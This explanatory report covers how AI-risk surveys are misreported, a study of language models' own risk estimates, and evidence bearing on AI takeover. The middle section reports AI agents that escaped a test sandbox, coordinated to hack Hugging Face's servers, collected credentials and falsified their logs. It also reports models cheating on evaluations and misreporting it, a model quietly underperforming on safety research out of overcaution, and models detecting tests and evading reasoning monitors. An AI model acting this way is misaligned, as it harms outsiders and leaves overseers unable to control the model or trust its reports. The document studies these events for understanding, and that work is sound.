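| *New York Times* essay | Half of "over 700" top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI systems |
| Harris's website | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | People's inability to control AI |
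| Tegmark in *Time* | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | AI |

The "over 700" is the number of people who took any part of the survey. They had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and many of them presumably had no connection to the leading companies. The essay also leaves out that the question was about losing control of AI. On the question about AI advances in general, the median that year was 5%.

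Harari and colleagues compared the situation to boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it think there is a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone on board. Sundin objected that nobody knew how to build this airplane, so asking about its safety was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. But the comparison also makes a question with no deadline sound like one about the next few hours, and it counts everyone who publishes on machine learning as an engineer of the same plane.

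Sundin made a mistake in the other direction and calculated a response rate of 4% for the question by dividing its 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited to the survey, though most respondents never saw the question. The survey's overall response rate of 17% is a much better guide.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a different result from the same survey. It reports that 48% of "738 attendees" of NeurIPS and ICML gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the survey's results page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), describes the respondents as researchers who had recently published at the two conferences. By Sundin's count, only 559 of them answered this question. Neither mistake changes the 48%, but the word "attendees" would make readers think the survey polled whoever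 was at the conferences.

The page then quotes prominent researchers, all of whom signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. It mentions that Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with two of them, but doesn't quote him. In a footnote, the site objects to single P(doom) figures. It argues that someone may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or that it can but won't, and that confusing the two could make people stop trying to prevent a disaster they could have avoided.

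### Misreading a median of 5%

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warned readers not to take a median probability of 5% to mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. Nearly half of the survey's respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The misreading matters because the public could reasonably treat worried researchers as a fringe if they were only one in twenty.

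Journalists found other ways to misread the median. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*, as it stood on January 11, 2024, explained the 2016 median by saying that half of researchers considered extinction overwhelmingly likely and the other half thought the chance negligible. But someone who answers 6% is above the median and still thinks extinction very unlikely. According to AI Impacts, only 3% of the 2016 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 50% or more. (That share had risen to 9% by 2022, a change that the steady median of 5% hides.)

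Other reports on the 2023 round made researchers seem less worried than they were:

- The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* said that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. The 48% applied only to respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and they had given *at least* 5%. Among all respondents, the share was about 58%.
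- Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* also dropped "at least" and reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance. Many of that majority had given much higher numbers.
- Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. On the question that named loss of control, the median was 10%.

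A Scientific American article that attacked the survey stated its result correctly. It reported that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and it named both outcomes, extinction and disempowerment.

### One number, several disasters

In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, Washington State's public affairs network, that the median view among researchers was about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The 10% figure matches the December 2024 round, but that question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts concedes in its FAQ that shortening the result to "extinction" can mislead, especially if "extinction" and "disempowerment" make people think of different causes.

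The survey question didn't include Scher's condition, "if we keep building it", either. A respondent who expected governments to stop dangerous development in time would have given a lower number for that reason, and might give a higher one if told to assume that development continues. So Scher describes a worse outcome than the survey did, but he may also understate the probability that respondents would give under his condition.

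NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. In the original Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. NDTV merged these into a single 10% chance. The highest estimate for any one risk was 21.5%, so the article understated how likely the panel thought a catastrophe was, although its headline was about a far worse outcome. By contrast, the University of Queensland, one of the institutions behind the study, began its announcement, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), with threats to national security, finance and the information technology sector.

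Individual estimates change in similar ways. Axios reports that Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, while *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him in 2024 putting the existential threat above 50%. NDTV reports him as saying there is a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade, but it quotes only the words "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me". There he is calling someone else's estimate reasonable, which is weaker than giving it as his own. Axios also lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% beside Hinton's figure, but Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction.

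A short summary can avoid these problems. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish report from November 2026, describes a survey by the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. It defines the outcome as extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, but the headline describes researchers as divided. Omni also mentions a group who gave no number because they thought too little is known, and a median would leave them out.

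### Fear at NeurIPS

Landymore's summary of Reisner's report from NeurIPS kept much of the criticism, including the complaint that Bengio said little about present harms. But the summary's headline was about AI industry insiders "living in fear", and it omitted the count of paper titles and the poll on what "AGI" stands for, the two figures that made the conference look less preoccupied with AGI.

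Bengio is the only frightened attendee Landymore names, and he isn't much of an industry insider. The summary then adds Hinton and Sam Altman of OpenAI, but Hinton's regret about his life's work dates from 2023, and Landymore doesn't connect Altman's remarks to the conference either. Readers' impression of fear at NeurIPS therefore comes partly from people who may not have been there.

### Do only 3% of researchers worry about extinction?

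Retellings of the University College London survey, in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, tend to understate how worried researchers are. Intelligibberish, a small website, reported the result under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The line below the headline correctly says that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their *top* concern, but the article later states as fact that most researchers aren't worried about it, which the survey couldn't show.

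The survey's own team shares some of the blame. The headline of an article by Karanam, who worked on the survey, is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by the answer "Our survey suggests not". The text is more carefully worded. It reports that 3% were "most worried" about that threat and that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

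Intelligibberish also repeats a mistaken claim from Field's abstract, that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. Checking the abstract would not have revealed the mistake.

### What 241 language models answered

Language models now repeat these numbers too. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena asked 241 models ESPAI's general question on November 6, 2026. He asked each model for a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated the question five times at every reasoning setting and compared the answers with those researchers gave to the same question in 2023.

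| | 241 language models | 1,321 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how much the models agree, because each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher gave only one. The variation between runs suggests that single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers' spread.

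Language models agreeing on about 10% is weaker evidence than 241 experts reaching that figure separately, because the models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published expert polls and articles about them. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appear in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk notes that more of the explanations may have relied on them without mentioning them. Developers' efforts to align their models may also have made the answers more alike. A journalist who gets 10% from each of five chatbots may therefore not have five independent estimates.

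The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance had been circulating for years, and the models may have picked up the 10% figure from it. They weren't simply repeating the published answer to the question, since the 2023 median was 5%.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but raised the top of their range. Kauk suggests that capable models might be starting to understand what they can do, but stresses that the results don't show this. The expensive models may just have absorbed more of what people have written about AI risk.

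Loss of control over AI was the cause given in 88% of the models' answers. However, the prompt had listed four causes and described how each could lead to disaster. The researchers saw no such list, so even the probabilities aren't perfectly comparable. A better test would be to train a model on text without published estimates and see whether its estimate is still 10%.

### How to check a headline

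A reader can catch most of these mistakes by looking for five facts in the original survey:

- Who was asked: conference authors, company staff, safety specialists or people who chose to speak up.
- How many answered that particular question, and how many of those who were asked it did not.
- Which outcome the question named, and whether people could survive it.
- By when it had to happen, and whether respondents had to assume anything, such as that HLMI will exist.
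- Whether the number is a median, a mean or a share of respondents. If it's a share, it needs a threshold, such as "at least 10%".

An accurate summary of the December 2024 round of ESPAI would be: "About one in ten of the conference authors invited took part. Of the 1,489 who answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Only one of the three versions of the question included a 100-year deadline."

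## What have AI systems done that bears on takeover?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to pass a test. Nobody had told them to attack, and they recognized in their written reasoning that it went beyond their task. They lost their access within days. Nobody has documented an AI system that gained lasting power despite people's attempts to take it back.

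The behavior of existing AI systems is more direct evidence about takeover than surveys, which only record what researchers believe. To take over, AI systems would have to be able to gain and hold power, tend to act against people's instructions, and face human checks too weak to stop them. All three conditions are necessary, because a highly capable system that always obeyed wouldn't take over, nor would a disobedient one that people could easily switch off.

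The evidence comes from both staged tests and real use. Researchers who stage a test know what they set up and can repeat it, but the system may act differently outside the test. Incidents in real use don't have that problem, but they are rarer, and it's harder to tell what caused them.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so in every run they completed.

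AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the part of the network used for research, without advice from AISI on how to do it. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

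| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is very likely above 75%. The models also formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks.

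Several conditions made this easier than attacking a well-defended real company:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks that the public versions have.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials.
- One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.

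For the question of takeover, the test's most important limitation is that it had no defenders. A security team that noticed the intruder could have shut it out at any point in those 15 hours, and an AI system trying to hold power would face people who react. But AISI thinks its results are a lower bound on what these models can do, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve their performance.

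Many real networks are also less well defended than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, though he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He expects freely downloadable models to have similar skills during 2027. The main worry there is criminal use, but it also means that others besides OpenAI and its rivals will have to keep such systems under control.

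### Doing AI research

Running the world would take far more ability than hacking a company. Hubinger and other worried researchers expect AI systems to gain that ability by doing AI research and improving themselves, so it matters how well the systems can do this.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the safety documentation thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI has commercial reasons to advertise its progress, but it has less reason to exaggerate this rating, because a high risk rating commits it to stronger safeguards.

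Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports contrary evidence from two case studies in which agents worked on questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Normal Tech argues that most tests of AI research ability use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, while real research often has no easy way to verify success.

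This difference matters for self-improvement because a system that does well only when a computer can mark its work would still need people to choose the questions and spot wrong answers. But there were only two case studies, and their agents were older than the models AISI tested in December. The studies show that self-improvement without people had not arrived by mid-2026, but they don't show how far away it is.

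### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important evidence on AI systems' tendency to disobey comes from an incident that began as a staged test and spread to real computers. There are two detailed accounts, both from August 26, 2026. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). These three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

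OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. It gave the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, but intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. By mistake, many of the problems were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. Agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

On July 8 one of the agents started a message board that other agents could read. By July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They also got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6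 Sol, which was already available to the public with more safeguards.

The agents' aim was oddly small. Most already had the answers they needed, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents feared, and they could have submitted their answers days earlier.

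Nothing here suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone. The incident does bear on several steps of the argument for takeover, though.

#### Unintended goals

OpenAI wanted the agents to solve hacking problems under certain rules, but many of them pursued a passing score. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had then reinforced it. This fits the worried researchers' claim that training can produce goals nobody intended. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that such faults will show up early, since this one appeared in a test.

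#### Gathering access

Some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access, credentials and information that might help the group later. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and nobody had built a scenario to provoke it.

However, the agents showed little sign of a drive to preserve themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Some crashed or ended their own runs this way. This is only partly reassuring, because a group can gain power even if its members are expendable.

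#### Acting against known limits

The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in anyway. One agent stopped after writing that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and resumed.

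Other agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few disrupted the transfer of private data. The refusals show that the models' training against harmful behavior had some effect, but they didn't stop the attack because hundreds of other agents were willing to continue. When many copies of a model run at once, it isn't enough for most of them to behave well most of the time.

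#### Deception

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had succeeded in doing so in small trials. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to a private Hugging Face project. Whatever its reasons, the agent gave the code an innocent-sounding description that could mislead anyone who read it.

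### How the checks failed, and how they might have worked

In late May, more than a month before the attack, an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The company opened a security incident on July 5 after agents overloaded a shared service. Its staff closed some gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase an earlier message board. But the people in charge of the response didn't know that the board existed or how much the agents were communicating, so they let testing resume, and the agents had a new board within days.

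OpenAI detected the later activity on July 19, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The company argues that its existing safeguards would have made a large difference. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says the current version of those monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the software and instructions it uses for public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure on the same problems.

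If that is right, the July incident is better evidence of what happens inside AI companies than of how everyday AI products behave. But a takeover could also begin inside a company, where the most powerful models run first, often with fewer safeguards so that researchers can see what they can do.

The independent account also has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. They didn't study whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes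 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their analysis still ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's technical report.

### Has behavior improved since July?

Containment failed again two months later, on September 20, when an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot on the internet during a run designed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This incident was much smaller than the earlier one, and staff responded in hours rather than days. OpenAI then paused training and much of the other work on its most powerful models until it had taken more precautions.

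The company also scrapped the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes acted without asking for permission and didn't always report its actions accurately. This counts as a success for human checks, since people found the problem and acted on it before any public release.

Two staged tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had opposite results. OpenAI built a new test after the July incident to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the new model is better aligned and better at staying within its limits.

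AISI used simulations to test whether models would go beyond their task and attack outsiders by planting malicious code in software that other people use. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities to deal with simulated software developers. It often recognized the limits of its task in its reasoning but went past them.

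Both results could be correct. OpenAI wrote its test around a failure that it was already training its next models to avoid, so a model could learn to behave well in that situation without becoming more obedient in general. Attacks also fell substantially when AISI's instructions stated that anything not listed was out of bounds. This suggests that clear rules help, but people who give an AI system a long task can't list everything it shouldn't do.

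Models from companies other than OpenAI have misbehaved too, and not only by hacking other people's systems. In July, AISI reported that it had put five leading models through 475 test runs each and that all five had cheated, for instance by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) adds that the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time when AISI asked them about it.

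AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. It also found that more capable models didn't cheat more often, and it attributes the differences in cheating to how developers trained the models. This is mildly good news, because it means disobedience needn't increase with capability. But the same disobedience does more damage in a more capable system. In one badly configured test that had no solution, a model tried to reach AISI's own testing systems from the internet. The attempt did no harm, but AISI said it could have worked against weaker security.

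### Quietly doing worse work on safety

OpenAI reported on November 4 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on AI-safety research than on other research, without telling the people it was working for.

Staff first noticed this in everyday use, when the model abandoned solutions that worked, added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that didn't exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a researcher who was using the model to study how models sabotage work. The project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

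OpenAI then built a test from pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well on both.

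The company also looked at its employees' real requests:

| What happened | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Model decided in its reasoning to help less, without saying so | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Model expressed ethical doubts in its reasoning | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Model openly refused | 1.63% | 0.56% |

Explicit decisions to hold back in secret were therefore rare, at about one in 400 safety requests. But the model's reasoning seems to reveal only a small part of the problem. When OpenAI left out the test runs with open refusals, the gap fell from six percentage points to five. Leaving out those with an explicit plan to hold back reduced it only to 4.7 points. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also left out every run in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

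The doubts may therefore have caused the poor work, though runs that raise doubts could also differ in other ways. An experiment gives a better clue. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. The company's simplest explanation is that the model was overcautious. Much safety research looks suspicious out of context because it involves tasks like training a model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

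The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, calls silent sabotage of safety work perhaps the most misaligned thing a model could do, because a misaligned AI could use it to ensure its successors are misaligned too. The innocent explanation fits the data better so far, but the effect on researchers could be much the same. If a model has scruples about a safety experiment and quietly does it badly, researchers may conclude that a good method doesn't work. Such failures do more to weaken one of the main human checks on AI as companies hand more of this research to AI.

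### Why a good test result has come to mean less

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing how it behaves. These tests work less well if the model can tell it is being tested.

Suppose that half of all new models are trustworthy and always pass a certain test. The other half are untrustworthy and misbehave 80% of the time when they don't recognize that they are being tested. If they never recognize the test, a model that passes has an 83% chance of being trustworthy. If they instead recognize it 90% of the time and behave perfectly whenever they do, they will pass 92% of the time, and a pass will raise the chance that a model is trustworthy only from 50% to 52%. A failure would still show that a model is untrustworthy, but few models would fail.

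GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the AI news site Transformer. GPT-6 Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognize tests more often than its written reasoning shows. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, concluded that this made its own results much less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognizing tests.

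In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic also said that its models sometimes recognized a test and changed their behavior, and might be doing so more often than researchers can detect (summarized in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work inside the company.

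Many tests look artificial enough for a capable model to notice, so recognizing one doesn't prove that a model has something to hide. Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If GPT-6 Astra guessed that the people it attacked in AISI's simulation weren't real, it may have done things there that it would refuse to do elsewhere. The July incident is harder to explain this way, because agents carried on after writing that Hugging Face's systems were real.

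Reading a model's written reasoning is another check that is getting weaker. OpenAI considers it a bad sign if a model can change its written reasoning on request, because it might also leave things out. With reasoning of medium length, GPT-6 Astra followed such requests 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some staged tests, Astra carried out an attack without writing any reasoning. The monitors that OpenAI says would have caught the July agents in time depend heavily on this reasoning, so they might be less likely to catch a newer model that behaved the same way.

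AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

People can check on a model in other ways than reading what it writes. Monitors can track what it does, which is harder to disguise, and OpenAI is looking into methods that examine its internal activity. Most of the evidence that monitoring is getting harder comes from staged tests, some of which told the model to evade its monitors. In September, a monitor on a real training run needed only 15 minutes.

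### What nobody has observed

In each of the real incidents, people regained control. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model. Its account doesn't describe any attempt by the agents to resist these steps or to copy the model to computers outside the company. None of the incidents gave an AI system control of an army, a government or an economy, even briefly.

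No one has shown that an AI system pursues power as a lasting goal across tasks. The July agents collected access to try to pass a test. GPT-6 Astra seems to have held back on safety research because of doubts about particular tasks.

A key question in the 2023 debate experiment was whether AI would be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown by 2030. The July agents did some of this. They got into other companies' computers and used them for their own purposes, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped it. They didn't show that they could survive once people knew about them and wanted them gone.

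We can rule out some of these things more confidently than others. If an AI system held lasting power against human opposition, the people opposing it would know. Hidden aims are much harder to rule out, since OpenAI took 11 days to discover even what hundreds of agents were openly writing to each other on its own computers.

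## Can that evidence be turned into a probability?

The evidence can be turned into a probability, but the result will depend mostly on judgments that the evidence doesn't settle. In the best-known attempt, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070. Reviewers of his report gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face should perhaps change such estimates, but people disagree about how much and even in which direction.

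### Nothing to count

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. No AI takeover has ever happened, and nobody agrees on which past events are similar enough to count instead. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention some that forecasters have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these helps show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

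The absence of takeovers so far doesn't give a usable number either. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial after *n* trials without the event. If each of the 70 years since AI research began in 1956 counts as a trial, the chance of a takeover next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If only the four years since the release of ChatGPT count, it is 1/6, or 17%. If the trials are AI models and there have been a million of them, the chance for the next model is about one in a million. The rule doesn't specify which trials to count, and it assumes that future trials will be like past ones, which worried researchers deny.

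Counting smaller harms has the same problem. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a good trend. A trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would cover only current technology. Asteroids are different because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen.

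### Carlsmith's six steps

Without frequencies, a forecaster can still split the claim into parts and judge each one. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

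Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have come true.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
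| Some systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last step is partly a value judgment about how good a future run by AI systems would be. An AI takeover requires only the first five steps, so Carlsmith's figures imply a 5.4% chance of takeover.

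He had reasons to go both higher and lower on each number. On the third step, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control everywhere.

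Changing only the two 40% figures to 80% quadruples the result to about 21%. Someone certain of the first two steps, that companies will be able to build these systems and will have strong reasons to, would get only about 10%. Rapid progress in AI can therefore at most double Carlsmith's original answer, unless it also affects the later steps, for instance by leaving less time to make the systems safe.

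Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". The lowest and highest figures he found reasonable gave results of about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Nate Soares, one of the reviewers, thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low and partly blamed the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. He worried that the 5%, which lies between these, mostly reflected the number of steps.

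This objection is called the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post by jefftk (2016), quotes an account of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky says that, besides habitually choosing middling probabilities, people overlook other routes to the same outcome and don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough when they imagine the earlier ones coming true.

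Failing to update can make a large difference. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be good or bad at handling dangerous AI. If they are good at it, a trillion-dollar failure has a 10% chance of happening and then a 10% chance of growing into a takeover, so the chance of a takeover is 1%. If they are bad at it, both chances are 70%, so the chance of a takeover is 49%. The overall chance is the average of the two, 25%. Multiplying the average chance of each step, 40% × 40%, gives only 16%, which is too low. Once the first failure has happened, people are probably bad at handling AI, so the second step should get about 63% rather than 40%.

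The reviewers' estimates show signs of this effect. Soares got 77% from a three-step version and 69% from off-the-cuff figures for six steps. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave figures for the six steps that multiply to about 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. His overall figure may include disasters that don't fit the steps. Carlsmith's own three-step version also gave about 5%, but that is a weak defense, since he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

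Some outcomes do require many things to happen, though. Carlsmith's example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. jefftk points out that businesses often estimate how many people will finish a process by multiplying the shares who complete each stage, and that this works fairly well. But a business can usually measure each stage and check the final estimate, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

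Soares also applied the method to survival. If humanity's survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its chance of surviving is only 22.5%. He offered these figures as an illustration, not as his own view. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. That is a good objection, but Soares was making the same kind of objection to the list of steps toward disaster. Multiplication can make either outcome look unlikely if the list includes conditions that the outcome doesn't strictly need.

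In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages can mislead in the other direction when the probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A few combinations of high figures can raise the average even if most combinations imply a low risk. Bates's best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, with a better-than-even chance that it is below 3%. But someone deciding how much to spend on safety should still care about the average, because safety measures are meant for the few high-risk cases.

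### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews. Twelve reviewers gave an overall estimate, and the median was about 3%. The table shows six of these estimates alongside Carlsmith's.

| Reviewer | Safe systems much harder to build | Trillion-dollar failures | Growth to full disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
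| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
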